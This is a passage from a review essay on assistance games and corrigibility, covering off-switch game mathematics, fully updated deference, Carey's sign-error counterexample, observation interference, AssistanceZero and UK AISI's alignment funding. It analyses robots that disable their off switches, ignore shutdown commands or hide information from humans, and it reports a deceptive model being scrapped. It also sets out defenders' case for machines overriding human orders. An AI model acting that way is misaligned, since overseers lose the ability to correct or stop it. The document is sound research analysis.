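*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) argues for machines that are uncertain about people's goals, but proves that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about can go on making mistakes indefinitely. It also shows that a human and a robot can learn as well as possible if they agree on what each of the human's requests means, but can do arbitrarily badly if they don't. Suppose a kitchen robot's owner puts out a red mug for coffee and the robot reads red as tea. It serves the wrong drink every morning, whereas a robot that ignored the mugs would be right half the time.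 Hadfield-Menell could find this weakness in his own proposal because it specified what the human and the robot each do.

A weakness of this defence is that researchers mostly vary the assumptions that have a symbol. For example, $\theta$ represents a person's fixed preferences, so a researcher can let $\theta$ change over time. But the assumptions that the robot maximises a reward and stands outside the world it acts on are built into the notation, and papers seldom list them. Researchers therefore mostly find errors that the formalism can express, and critics think the dangerous errors are ones it can't. A proof also can't establish that a stated assumption is true of people, because that requires observing them.

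### Machinery that already exists

A researcher who can write a safety problem as a POMDP can use algorithms developed over decades. Hadfield-Menell and his collaborators adapted standard POMDP solvers to compute equilibria in which the human teaches and the robot learns. With a new formalism, they would first have had to find out whether solutions exist and how hard they are to compute, and then write the software. Avoiding this work helps even when an idea is bad, because researchers can test and reject it sooner.

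Even with the inherited tools, though, researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, as *AssistanceZero* notes. Inherited theorems also depend on premises, and a premise that does no harm in one field can make the theorem useless in another.

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of research questions from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives an example. Suppose an employer knows only some of the things an employee could do. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll proved that the contract with the best guaranteed outcome for the employer pays the employee a fixed share of output. To see where the guarantee comes from, let the share be $\alpha$, and suppose the employer knows of one action that yields expected output $y_0$ at a cost $c_0$ to the employee. The employee will choose some other action, with output $y$ and cost $c\ge 0$, only if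 it leaves him at least as well off:

$$\alpha y-c\;\ge\;\alpha y_0-c_0\quad\Rightarrow\quad y\;\ge\;y_0-\frac{c_0}{\alpha}.$$

If the employee receives a half share, $y_0=100$ and $c_0=10$, then output is at least 80 and the employer keeps at least 40, even without knowing what else the employee might do. This guarantee looks ideal for supervising an AI system with unforeseen abilities.

But the theorem assumes that no available action can do the employer severe harm. Suppose the employee can take a gamble that costs him nothing and either earns 300 or destroys 1,000, at even odds, and that his pay can't fall below zero. He expects 75 from the gamble and 40 from honest work, so he gambles, and the employer expects to lose 425. UK AISI doesn't want to exclude sabotage when the agent is an AI system, and asks economists for the best mechanism when sabotage is possible. A safety researcher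 who had quoted the theorem without checking its assumptions would have been badly wrong. But the assumption was explicit, so the researcher could have checked it, which again supports the first argument for formalism.

### A language that other fields can read

AI research has borrowed in this way before. Hadfield-Menell told Perry that the field began with no clear idea of what intelligence was and turned to economics for a model of rational choice. Markov decision processes then became its "coordinating theory" of what a good agent is. A safety researcher who uses them can expect any AI researcher to follow the argument and criticise it, and an economist will recognise the relationship between an employer and an employee in it.

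UK AISI has built a research programme on this idea. Its alignment team takes a proposal for training safe systems and drafts a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. The team expects many of the gaps in the first draft to be well-defined problems in existing fields, which specialists who have never worked on alignment can solve in parallel. For instance, a safety case for debate must show that the rules reward correct answers and that training has taught the systems to play well. A game theorist can work on the rules while a learning theorist works on the training.

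To find such people, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million, on 30 July 2025. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) calls for researchers from many fields "who may never have considered this topic before". The institute says it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates.

The fund asks economists what an AI system will reveal to its overseers, and whether they could set rules that make it reveal more. These questions start from existing models of persuasion, in which a sender decides what to reveal to a receiver with different interests. UK AISI also identifies cases that the standard models don't fit. A developer can change the sender's goals by retraining it, so a system that knows it is in training may choose its behaviour to avoid being modified. AI systems may also be able to show one another their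 code, which would let them make commitments, or collude, in ways people can't.

A proof that honesty is the best strategy in equilibrium applies only to systems that training has brought close enough to that equilibrium. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* raises the question of whether anyone can detect a system that has got stuck elsewhere. It also calls for guarantees about agents that can run on real hardware, rather than idealised reasoners that no computer could run. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* covers the question of which supervision schemes can work in principle and which provably can't. The programme for reinforcement learning theory includes proving when an agent can't exploit its reward or hide its capabilities.

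UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and a fund that grew to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the first 60 grants to 20 February 2026. One went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. Part of their project concerns "memory design": a developer can design a system to forget, which an employer can't do with an employee. The government expected a second round, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later announced that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

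A shared language can draw people into the field, but it also limits what they work on, and it is too early to know whether they will find anything. Chan's reviewers wanted theorems, and the project was narrowed until it had some. Hadfield-Menell said on the AXRP podcast (Filan 2021) that part of the motivation for assistance games would never have passed peer review in 2015. That part concerned the limits on what people can deliberately communicate about their goals.

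UK AISI, which funds theoretical work, concedes that because researchers find it hard to tell which problems are critical, they concentrate on the theoretically appealing or empirically tractable ones and neglect others. This is very nearly the streetlight objection. The safety case is meant to correct for it, because a problem is listed only if the argument for safety fails without a solution to it. That works as long as the argument is the right one and its gaps are small enough to hand to researchers. A commenter on the agenda doubted that all of them are. If "systematic human error" grows to cover every way people can be wrong, it becomes as large as the alignment problem, and nobody can formalise it first and apply the formalism later.

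### A tool for analysis

When Filan asked what people should not expect from assistance games, Hadfield-Menell answered that they are primarily an analytical tool. He didn't claim that building current systems as players of such games would meaningfully reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. Such a system would have to track its uncertainty about human goals, and he thought no existing method of inference could do this for a system capable enough to be a threat. The theory could help researchers identify targets and likely points of failure, and decide where to invest, above all in methods for estimating uncertainty about what people value.

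An assistance game models the person who sets a robot's objective. In a typical paper, the robot already has an objective and optimises it. In a laboratory, as Hadfield-Menell described it to Perry, somebody writes down an objective, watches what the robot does, changes the objective and runs it again. Graduate students teach one another this craft, but it isn't described in the papers. Modelling the person makes it possible to analyse how much a given way of instructing a machine conveys and what happens when the instructions are poor. Hadfield-Menell considers mistakes about objectives worse than mistakes about physics. A robot that is wrong about how a cup falls can correct itself by dropping cups, but it can't learn from cups that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

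The analysis can show what a robot must assume to take speech as an instruction. If the owner says "less sugar, please", a robot that runs ordinary IRL on his speech learns how he likes to talk but nothing about how he likes his coffee. To take the sentence as an instruction, it has to assume that he spoke in order to affect what it does next, and the assistance game adds that assumption.

One alignment researcher who likes the framework found it more useful for thinking about deployment, when a user is present, than about training, when people are mostly absent. This gap is serious because many critics expect the dangerous aims to form during training. The modesty of the defence is also a little too convenient, because if nobody intends to build the system, no broken system can count against the theory. Its defenders need to explain what would count as failure instead.

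### Russell's case for uncertain machines

Stuart Russell, who was one of Hadfield-Menell's doctoral supervisors and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, is more ambitious. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, proposes three principles for building machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
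3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

He considers the uncertainty crucial to building machines that are provably beneficial however intelligent they become. People can't fully state their values, so the machine has to be built to respond to those values without a full statement of them.

Russell was still making this case in October 2026, in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Tests had shown that a model OpenAI planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive, and OpenAI had scrapped it. According to InternetUA's report of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell regrets the word "alignment", which he first used in 2014, because people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, and he thinks nobody can do that. Under what he calls the standard model of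 AI, a person fixes the objective and the machine pursues it. That was fine for a laboratory robot that could do little more than roll to the lift and greet a visitor. With a machine that has many more options in the real world, the designer is in the position of King Midas, whose wish for everything he touched to turn to gold was granted literally.

In *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, Russell applied the idea to chatbots. Their training rewards them for pleasing the user, so they give flattering answers, even false ones. He proposed instead a system that is never completely sure of its goal and considers humanity's interests as well as the user's.

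The first principle, like the assistance game, assumes that somebody can give a machine an objective and ensure that the machine keeps it. The word "provably" raises a separate problem, because the property to be proved must first be defined. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell wants developers to demonstrate the necessary safety properties before release, as the makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. Yet in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he says that it is hard to define exactly what "safe" means for AI, though fairly easy for an aeroplane. This difficulty is a reason to do more formal work, since no regulator can check a property that nobody has defined, but it doesn't show that the assistance game contains the right definition.

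### One link at a time

Critics often urge researchers to attack the hard part of the problem directly. A writer on LessWrong replied that the hard part may be out of reach for now, and used ChatGPT as an example of how modest steps led to systems that had seemed impossible in 2014. ChatGPT was a fine-tuned GPT-3, which was a scaled-up GPT-2, which was one version of the transformer. The transformer kept one component of an older kind of network, attention, and dropped the rest.

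The writer didn't expect anyone to stumble on a solution to alignment in the same way, or at least not before stumbling on superintelligence. But if the solution needs insights far beyond present understanding, researchers have to start with the steps closest to what they already understand, and nobody knows which step comes first. Most of their work will turn out not to lead to the solution. In the meantime, they should keep checking whether they can tackle the hard part yet.

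The steps that led to ChatGPT are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Even so, people who built language models could measure progress at every step, because a better model predicts text better. A theorist with a new result about assistance games has no comparable measure. The argument also defends agent foundations as well as it defends borrowed formalisms, since either might contain the first step. Researchers can also work backwards from the goal. A safety case starts from the final claim, that the system is safe, and works back to whatever is missing. These objections leave only a reasonable warning against dismissing a result merely because it is far from the hard part.

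### The price of starting afresh

If the borrowed tools are inadequate, the obvious alternative is to make new ones, but the streetlight objection can apply to those too. A researcher whose work was once funded by MIRI, Soares's institute, commented under Wentworth's essay that the broad aims of agent foundations were essential to any serious approach to alignment. But the researcher faulted MIRI for engaging too little with earlier research, which the comment attributed to hubris, and for looking for problems to suit its tools rather than the reverse.

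Isolation had other drawbacks. The commenter described MIRI as something of an echo chamber, and thought that when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. Another participant worried that theorists in agent foundations get no reliable feedback on whether their mathematics is leading anywhere useful. The first commenter proposed a separate research community that combines mathematical theory with experiments to test it.

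Wentworth is less opposed to borrowing existing tools than his essay might suggest. He said in the comments that he wanted physicists largely because they know a lot of applied mathematics. In his view, people usually start making progress on a hard problem when they notice an analogy with something familiar and try the tools that worked there. So both camps borrow, and they disagree mainly about whether a researcher should start with the problem or the tool.

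MIRI's faults may be particular to that organisation, and a field sometimes needs a new concept. UK AISI hopes that formalising the right intuition could do for AI security what entropy did for information theory. Claude Shannon introduced entropy as a measure of information in 1948. He defined it with established probability theory, but no existing solver would have found the definition for him.

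### What counts as a usable result

Defenders say that the formalisms have produced concrete and usable results. That could mean any of four things, listed here from the least to the most demanding:

1. A proof that exposes a flaw. Somebody shows that a plan can fail even when its stated assumptions hold, or that a small change in those assumptions ruins it. The mismatched mug code is an example. The result tells people what not to rely on, but the flaw may belong to a plan nobody was going to use.
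2. A diagnosis that predicts a failure. The theorist says in advance how a real system will go wrong, and it does. The prediction has to be more specific than common sense would have given, and it has to come before the failure, since almost any formalism can describe an accident afterwards.
3. An algorithm that works in simulation. The method runs and beats a sensible alternative. The usual weakness is the simulated human, who may be a short program that errs in just the way the algorithm expects.
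4. A method used on deployed models. Engineers apply it to systems that the public uses. It counts in favour of a formalism only if they needed the formalism to arrive at it, and adoption alone doesn't show that it makes anyone safer, because companies also adopt methods that make products more pleasant.

UK AISI considers a theoretical protocol useless until somebody finds an efficient way to implement it. A proof that a plan fails can be useful without an implementation, because an engineer who learns of it can drop the plan immediately.

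## Do assistance games make machines accept correction?

A robot rewarded for serving coffee earns nothing more once it is switched off, so a capable one has a reason to stop people from using its off switch. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its operators, and an ordinary MDP gives a robot no reason to be corrigible. The most ambitious claim for assistance games is that a robot unsure of what people want will let them switch it off, because it can learn something from the person who might press the switch.

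### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to one decision. A robot is considering an action worth $u$ to a human. She knows $u$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without asking her, which yields $u$; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait while she either allows it or switches the robot off. As in any assistance game, the robot's payoff is the same as hers.

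A rational human lets the action go ahead only if $u$ is positive, so waiting is worth $\max(u,0)$. Whatever $u$ turns out to be, this is at least as large as $u$ and at least as large as 0. Averaging over the robot's beliefs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[u],0).$$

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do by itself, so waiting is never a mistake. The advantage of waiting is

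$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)],\;\mathbb{E}[\max(-u,0)]\big\},$$

which is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. If the robot would otherwise have acted, waiting avoids the bad outcomes. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, waiting keeps the good ones. This is a version of a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision worse. Here the information is whether she presses the switch.

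The proof needs a human who never errs. To see what happens when she does, suppose the kitchen robot finds an old tin of coffee and considers throwing it away. These numbers are only an illustration. Throwing it away is worth +10 if the owner has finished with it, which has probability $p$, and −10 if he is saving it. If the robot asks, he gives the wrong answer with probability $e$. Acting at once is worth $10p-10(1-p)=20p-10$. Waiting is worth

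$$p\cdot 10(1-e)-(1-p)\cdot 10e=10p-10e.$$

Waiting therefore beats acting only while $e<1-p$. (If $p$ is below one half, the robot's other option is to switch itself off, and the condition becomes $e<p$.)

| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Wait, owner never errs | Wait, owner errs 10% of the time | Waiting is better while $e$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.6$ | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.4 |
| $p=0.95$ | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 0.05 |

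If the owner errs 10% of the time, the less confident robot asks and the more confident one throws the tin away. The robot has a $1-p$ chance of being wrong if it acts, so it defers only when the owner's chance of being wrong is lower.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general version of this trade-off. Let the robot's belief about $u$ be a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\pi(u)$ be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. Then

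$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{du}\right]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow $u$. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her interventions were as random as lightning. When the robot is confident and she is erratic, the second term is larger and the robot stops deferring. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

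A designer could preserve deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. In the group's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian value. Uncertainty above that value made it defer more but help less, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

The robot's uncertainty also shrinks over time. It may notice that the owner has bought fresh coffee, or that he dusts the old tin every Sunday. Each clue tends to push $p$ towards 1 or 0. When $p$ is near 1 the robot throws the tin away, and when $p$ is near 0 it leaves the tin alone. Either way it doesn't ask first, because it has little left to learn from the switch.

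MIRI, the organisation Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, calls this the problem of fully updated deference and has raised it as an objection to the work of Russell's centre at Berkeley. MIRI rejects the idea that people could persuade an uncertain machine to shut down because they know something about its true objective that it doesn't. The machine would do better to find out what they know and then carry on without them.

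The tin example illustrates this too. At $p=0.6$, waiting for an owner who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. Suppose the robot could disable its switch, watch him for a week and then judge correctly 99% of the time. By the same formula, that plan is worth $6-0.1=5.9$, so the robot disables the switch. If the owner never erred, waiting would be worth 6, and the robot could not do better by watching him first. The problem in this game therefore depends on human error, but real owners do make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded in their conclusion that their robot learns about the objective only from the human's decision about the switch, and that with other sources available it might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

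Many defenders think a good assistant should behave like this. If the robot understands what the owner wants and is right more often than he is, obeying him makes him worse off by his own standards. One defender compared the owner to an enraged toddler who wishes its parents dead. Even parents who cared only about the toddler's interests wouldn't oblige. Smitha Milli and colleagues gave this view formal support in 2017, proving that a robot with correct beliefs about the human's reward parameter can't do worse on average by departing from human orders. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether treating shutdown as mere evidence is desirable, as Milli's group thought, or a flaw.

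Those who call it a bug want an off switch for the case where the machine's beliefs are wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates this with a story in which people celebrate building an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences instead of its own. The AI then announces that it will tile the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, though it isn't quite sure which colour that is. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to consult people about the colour, but it is certain about the paperclips, so nothing people say will change its mind about them.

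Supporters and critics of assistance games want different things from corrigibility. If we expect a machine to eventually learn the right values, its growing independence is a sign of success. Many critics expect that nobody will get the learning procedure exactly right, and they hoped corrigibility would let people survive that failure. Uncertainty about the reward can't provide that protection by itself, because the machine's readiness to defer depends on the same beliefs that may be wrong.

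### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a worked example of this worry. A robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 if $\theta=0$ and −50 if $\theta=1$. Both values of $\theta$ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. In 90% of cases, the programmers write the risky action's reward correctly as $2-52\theta$. In the other 10%, they make a sign error and write $2+52\theta$, so the robot values the risky action at 2 if $\theta=0$ and 54 if $\theta=1$.

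Both numbers are greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about $\theta$. It can still learn from the human's orders, but what it learns doesn't change its choice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the loss of 50 lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown command after the first move doesn't help, because the faulty robot thinks that continuing is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0, so it ignores the command.

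Carey then changed the game so that the robot shuts down on command, without weighing whether it should. The human can now order the safe action and, if the robot disobeys, order it to shut down. This strategy earns 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the place where the command works, a faulty one will, and the game's value is negative again.

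He tried to remove that incentive by rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, a working robot also shuts itself down and does nothing useful. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise have received, an approach known as utility indifference, the robot accepts shutdown when avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward. But it avoids the button if it gains even slightly by doing so, for instance by using the button's parts for something else.

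Milli's theorem doesn't cover these cases, because the faulty robot's beliefs are wrong and more evidence won't correct them. Her group had proposed that the robot obey for a fixed number of steps and then test how well its model predicts the human's orders. Carey thought such a check protects only against the errors it can detect. He preferred a shutdown mechanism that works as long as one small, verified module is correct, because the alternative requires an entire prior distribution to be right.

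Carey chose his numbers so that the game would fail, so they don't show how often real systems contain such errors. But a single counterexample is enough to refute a claimed guarantee, and he found this one without a new theory of agency. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Tom Everitt later worked out conditions under which an assistance-game agent does shut down when it should. The conditions are demanding for an emergency safeguard. Among other things, the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent must know everything the human has observed apart from her values.

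Some researchers have since stopped trying to derive corrigibility from uncertainty alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all the standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment where it could switch itself off or tamper with its reward. It proposes ranking several reward functions in strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the ones for safety. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify an existing goal so that the agent neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its shutdown button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) stays within the assistance game, but requires that blocking a shutdown instruction always be worse for the robot than complying.

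A toddler passenger remains a problem for all such rules, since nobody wants a car that obeys every passenger. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) responds by defining the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the shutdown behaviour people want may vary with the circumstances. It also drops the usual ban on an agent encouraging a shutdown request, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage one. That seems sensible, but somebody still has to specify the circumstances, and may make mistakes in doing so too.

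### When the machine knows more than the person

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. The machines people worry about would have more sensors and think faster, so they would often know things their overseers didn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each side private information and found that even a perfectly aligned machine, working with a perfectly rational human, may act without giving her the chance to switch it off.

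In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code written for one version or the other, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
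| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks first, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so she agrees. The pair earn 1 on average. Suppose instead that the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from being asked that the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. With modern code, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The pair now earn 1.75 on average overall, and no other plan does as well.

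If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and they would earn 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely have the final say. A more limited channel can instead make the assistant defer less. Giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can also make the assistant defer less, although more information for either side never lowers the payoff the pair can achieve.

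They also proved that if the human knows everything the machine knows, some optimal plan has the machine always defer, and that if the machine knows everything the human knows, some optimal plan has it never defer. The second result is close to a formal statement of fully updated deference, and it applies even when neither side knows the full truth.

The model still makes some generous assumptions, including that the human is rational, that there is only one decision, and that asking has no downside. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave had already shown in 2022 that the original result depends on the last of these. In the tin example, a robot that is 95% sure gains only 0.5 by asking an owner who never errs, so it wouldn't ask if the interruption reduced the payoff by more than that.

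An aligned assistant may also have reasons to keep people less informed. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, define interference as choosing an action that gives the human less information than another with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They found three incentives for it:

- The assistant may use interference as a signal. If it blocks an observation only under certain conditions, a human who knows its policy learns that those conditions hold.
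- It may want to learn her preferences. Suppose a kitchen robot's owner is choosing between a dark and a light roast and can see that one bag is stale. She takes the other bag whatever her taste. If the robot hides the date, her choice reveals which roast she likes.
- It may want to prevent a mistake. A person who chooses worse when she has all the facts may do better with fewer.

The first incentive can arise even when both sides play optimally. If we judge the assistant's policy as a whole instead of each action separately, there is always some optimal pair of policies without interference, but that pair may rely on a code no real person would use. The second incentive disappears if the human plays optimally or has a channel for stating her preferences. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated, though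 less certain, beliefs about the world. A real user doesn't know the system's policy, so she can't count on her beliefs being well calibrated.

This means auditors can't conclude that an assistant has bad aims just because it hides information. It also means that giving a machine the right objective, which is already the hardest part of the problem, wouldn't be enough to make it transparent or easy to stop.

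### Larger games

These games have only a handful of outcomes, and researchers can solve them by hand. But a useful assistant has to make long sequences of decisions about goals that are hard even to list. Private observations add to the difficulty because, as Emmons and colleagues note, they make the game as hard to solve as any other decentralised POMDP.

With three human actions and ten possible wishes, the coordinator in the original method has to consider 59,049 rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human knows her own wish to avoid most of this work. For a given robot plan, a program can work out what she would do under each wish in turn, which takes about 30 evaluations. This reduces the computation by an exponential factor, still finds the optimal solution, and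 no longer requires the human to be rational. In the larger problems that this method could solve, the human taught the robot through her actions, and the robot did better because it interpreted them as teaching.

The planner still has to account for how the robot's beliefs might develop, which becomes infeasible with very many goals. Cassidy Laidlaw and a Berkeley group that included Russell gave up on exact solutions. For *AssistanceZero*, they built a version of the video game Minecraft in which an assistant helps a human build a house, but only the human can see the plan. The two players work in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks with over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any moment. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 for each incorrect one. The test houses don't appear in training.

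The group first fixed a model of the human, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone, and trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. An assistant that doesn't know the plan usually places blocks wrongly at first, so the clearest thing it learns early on is to stop building. The shared score also depends on what the human does, so it is a noisy measure of the assistant's own performance.

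One attempted fix rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. The group warned that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place more blocks. The change is small and natural for an engineer to make, but it removes the shared reward that every argument for deference depends on.

Their successful algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. That search requires the reward for each move and the state that follows it. An assistant has neither, because the reward depends on the human's hidden plan and the next state depends on what the human does. So the group trained a neural network to predict the block at each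 location and the human's next action, as well as to choose moves and estimate their value. The search uses these predictions in place of the unknown reward and next state.

The choice of human model mattered too. The group recorded five people over 18 building sessions, with an experienced player assisting in half of the sessions. Models that maximised reward predicted people badly and built much too fast. Models that imitated the recordings predicted people well but built too slowly, finishing about 41% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. The group chose a combination of imitation and search, which finished 75%.

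For comparison, they also trained two assistants in ways that resemble the early training of language models. One learned to predict human actions from 10,000 simulated sessions, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The other started from that model and learned to imitate the expert human assistant, a step called supervised fine-tuning. These are the averages in simulation:

| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
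|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO, basic | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation | PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and search | Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and search | Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
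| Imitation and search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well with search turned off after training, so extra computation during use doesn't explain its lead over PPO.

The group then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three assistants. They rated the expert human 4.0 on a five-point helpfulness scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the fine-tuned assistant 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from correction. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

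The Minecraft experiment answers Chan's complaint that assistance games were too hard to apply to complicated settings. It is weaker evidence that they could replace RLHF, because it included no full RLHF system for comparison. The group reasonably explained that people would find it hard to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, and that standard methods don't allow for a second player.

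The experiment also provides little evidence about shutdown, because nobody tried to stop an assistant that was confidently wrong. An assistant that breaks the extra blocks has inferred a better plan from the player's action, which it can do because its model of the player is good enough. Laidlaw's group hopes to extend the method to chatbots, with one language model playing a user who has a task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that merely fooled the user would then score badly, and one that asked a useful question would score well. But the judge's verdict would become the reward, and if the judge were systematically wrong, the assistant would have the same problem as Carey's faulty robot.

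### Guarantees and easy signals

In July 2026, two groups produced new results on solving assistance games. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and her co-authors study a human and an assistant who play many rounds. In each round, the human acts on a wish that may differ from the last one, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. They start without a shared code and must develop one.

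With ten wishes and three actions on each side, there are already $3^{10}\times 3^{3}$, or about 1.6 million, possible joint plans. The group's algorithms run in a reasonable time and guarantee roughly a fraction $1-1/e$, or 63%, of what the best fixed plan would have earned. Any shortfall below that level grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, at about $T^{3/4}$, or about $\sqrt T$ if the two sides agree beforehand on how to encode the assistant's policies. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 per round without this agreement and 0.01 with it.

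The figure of 63% comes from a problem with diminishing returns. The assistant's plan pairs each human action with a response, and the human picks the pair that best serves her wish. Each new pair adds less to the plan's value because the existing pairs already serve some wishes. Efficient algorithms for problems of this kind can reach $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the optimum. The group proved that no efficient algorithm for assistance games can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

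The proof assumes that the human follows her half of the algorithm, which means computing a new joint plan from all her past wishes. It also assumes that the assistant sees the true reward after every round, whereas a real assistant sees at best an imperfect sign of it, such as a thumbs-up. Finally, it assumes that her wishes are fixed before play begins. The group proved that learning faces fundamental limits if wishes can depend on earlier rounds, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that changes what its user wants.

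In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac look instead for games in which a single human action can settle the goal. In their example, the human and then the robot each add one block to a tower of two. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose she wants both at the side, and the robot starts with probability $b$ on that shape. A robot that uses ordinary IRL assumes that she ignores it. If she wanted the first shape she would have to place her block at the side, while for the second she might equally well place it on top. When she places it at the side, the robot's belief in the first shape rises to

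$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ was 0.2, it is now 0.33. The robot still assigns a higher probability to the second shape, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and also completes the wrong shape. Whenever $b$ is below one third, nothing she can do will get her the shape she wants.

Lazarski and Fisac's robot assumes that the human has thought about how a slightly unreliable IRL robot would respond. Someone who wanted the second shape would do slightly better by placing her block on top, so if she places it at the side, she must want the first shape. If she is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain after one move, whatever it believed before. The method checks each combination of goal, human action and robot action once, so it takes no longer than planning with a known goal.

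This works only when every goal has its own signal and sending a signal carries no penalty. The robot's certainty is also fragile. For starting beliefs below one third, the human's reliability has to grow exponentially as the imagined IRL robot becomes a sharper optimiser, and a human who fumbled a block could make the real robot sure of the wrong goal. Lazarski and Fisac reply that their robot still responds more to human cues than an IRL robot does, which gives people more control. "Corrigible" in their title means that the human can redirect the robot towards her goal, although she has no off switch.

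### What the objection gains and loses

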